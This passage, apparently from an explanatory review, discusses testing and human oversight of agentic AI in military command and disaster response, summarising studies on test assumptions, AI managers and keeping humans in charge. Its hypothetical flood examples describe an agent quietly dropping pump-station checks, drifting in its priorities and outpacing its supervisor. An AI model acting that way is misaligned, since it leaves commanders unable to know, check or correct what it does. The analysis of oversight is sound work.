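The commander still decides, but an agent that chooses which sources to consult also influences what the commander can know. Suppose the flood commander's staff agent stops checking the pump stations because they have been quiet all day. The three options it gives the commander may all be sensible but depend on the pumps working.

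The Pentagon has promised rigorous testing. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether current methods can provide it. They collected 240 testing practices from military and government documents and identified eight assumptions behind them, all of which AI agents weaken.

| What testers assume | Why it may not hold for an agent | Example from the flood |
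|---|---|---|
| They can describe in advance what the system will do and what data it will use | The agent picks its own sources, tools and steps | The staff agent begins to rely on social media posts, which nobody tested |
| The system stays the same after the test | It keeps memories, and its priorities can shift | After a dry summer, the agent treats high river readings as faults |
| Parts that work alone will work together | One agent's summary becomes another's input | The boat agent reports a road as "open" and the truck agent uses it |
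| A person can supervise the system | It adapts and delegates faster than the person can follow | The commander approves options without time to check them |

An agent's choices also vary from run to run, and each choice affects the next, so one successful trial is weak evidence of how the next will go. Even if an agent made the same choice 95% of the time at each of ten independent steps, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 60% of the time.

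Richard and colleagues argue that a system can pass every required test without giving anyone grounds to expect the same behaviour in the field. They think testers can still support narrower claims, such as that an agent behaves acceptably within a defined type of mission, while separate software blocks forbidden actions. The evidence would have an expiry date, and a named person would be responsible for the remaining uncertainty. For example, the flood commander might approve the staff agent for river floods in one county, using listed sources, until the next update.

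Their analysis covers only public documents, mostly American, British and from NATO, so secret programmes may already do better. They inferred the weaknesses by comparing testing methods with the properties of agents, without testing any agents. They also left it to later research to establish whether a person can supervise such a system, although the promise of human oversight depends on this.

### People who take orders from an AI

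Machines can be good at assigning work to people, as Gombolay and colleagues found with their scheduling robot. Agachan and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zohrehvand, Doshi and Gulati in which an AI manager improved the performance of human teams just by communicating with them.

Evidence from workplaces is less favourable. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) finds no measurable difference in performance when an AI takes a manager's role, and reports that workers dislike it, perhaps because they feel a loss of status or empathy. This need not contradict the experiments, because the robot can't affect the career of someone who builds Lego kits for an afternoon, and that person has little time to miss a human manager.

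Workers' accounts in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) suggest a problem that performance figures could miss. The workers assumed that the AI's assignments were correct, and had fewer chances to question them or to learn from managers and colleagues. One said that "there is so much less interaction". A commander depends on conversations with workers to hear bad news. A volunteer who knows that a loading bay is flooded may tell a supervisor, but can't report it to an app that only issues assignments.

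In *Gender bias in perception of human managers extends to AI managers*, Cui and Yasseri (2026) randomly assigned teams of three a human or an AI manager, presented as male, female or without a gender. They found gender bias towards both human and AI managers, so an organisation can't assume that its staff will see an AI manager as neutral.

Measures of performance and acceptance don't show whether people still feel responsible for what they do. A volunteer who follows an agent's list and puts insulin on an unrefrigerated truck may feel that the mistake is the agent's. Researchers could test this by having human and AI managers give the same wrong instruction, then recording who objects, who obeys and whom the participants blame.

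### Does a human have to stay at the top?

The case for keeping a human in charge of safety-critical work rests on four premises:

| Premise | Does it depend on current AI ability? |
|---|---|
| **Law:** someone must answer in law for serious harm, and an AI agent cannot | No |
| **Accountability:** a person can fairly answer only for what that person could understand and change | No, but more capable AI makes the condition harder to meet |
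| **Trust:** people must be willing to follow the leader's orders and report bad news to the leader | Partly |
| **Competence:** a person will make some decisions better, or catch mistakes that the AI misses | Mostly |

The legal premise holds until legislators change the law. A better model would not change the Australian rule that makes commanders liable for war crimes they recklessly ignore. But the premise establishes only that a person must answer for the result, and leaves open how many decisions that person has to make.

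Holding a commander accountable requires more, since it is unfair to blame someone who had no real chance to intervene. Progress in AI makes intervening harder, because a supervisor can't review every step of an agent that works as fast as those at US Army Cyber Command. Critics can fairly object that such a supervisor is there only to take the blame. The best reply is to adopt Hepworth and colleagues' idea of human command and also have the supervisor approve any irreversible step. If the supervisor can't follow even those steps, the organisation has to slow the agent down or narrow its task, because adding a signature would not make anyone accountable.

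People could come to trust agents more as the agents build up good records. But a family asked to leave its home may want to hear the reason from a person, however accurate the agent's forecast is. That preference may fade with experience, and it may differ between decisions such as scheduling trucks and ordering an evacuation.

Progress in AI is more likely to undermine the premise about competence than the others. AI-only teams already did best in McNeese and colleagues' emergency game, though the agents had trained extensively for it. If an agent makes better decisions than a person would, a human who often overrules it will cause harm. But someone also has to decide how to weigh food against power, and skill at prediction can't settle that. The people affected have a claim to make that choice, or to choose who makes it.

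Because of the gaps that Richard and colleagues describe, an agent could become more competent than human commanders before anyone can show that it will outperform them in the next flood. Until testers can close those gaps, a cautious organisation would let the agent plan routes and loads but leave evacuation orders and control of the last diesel reserve to the commander.
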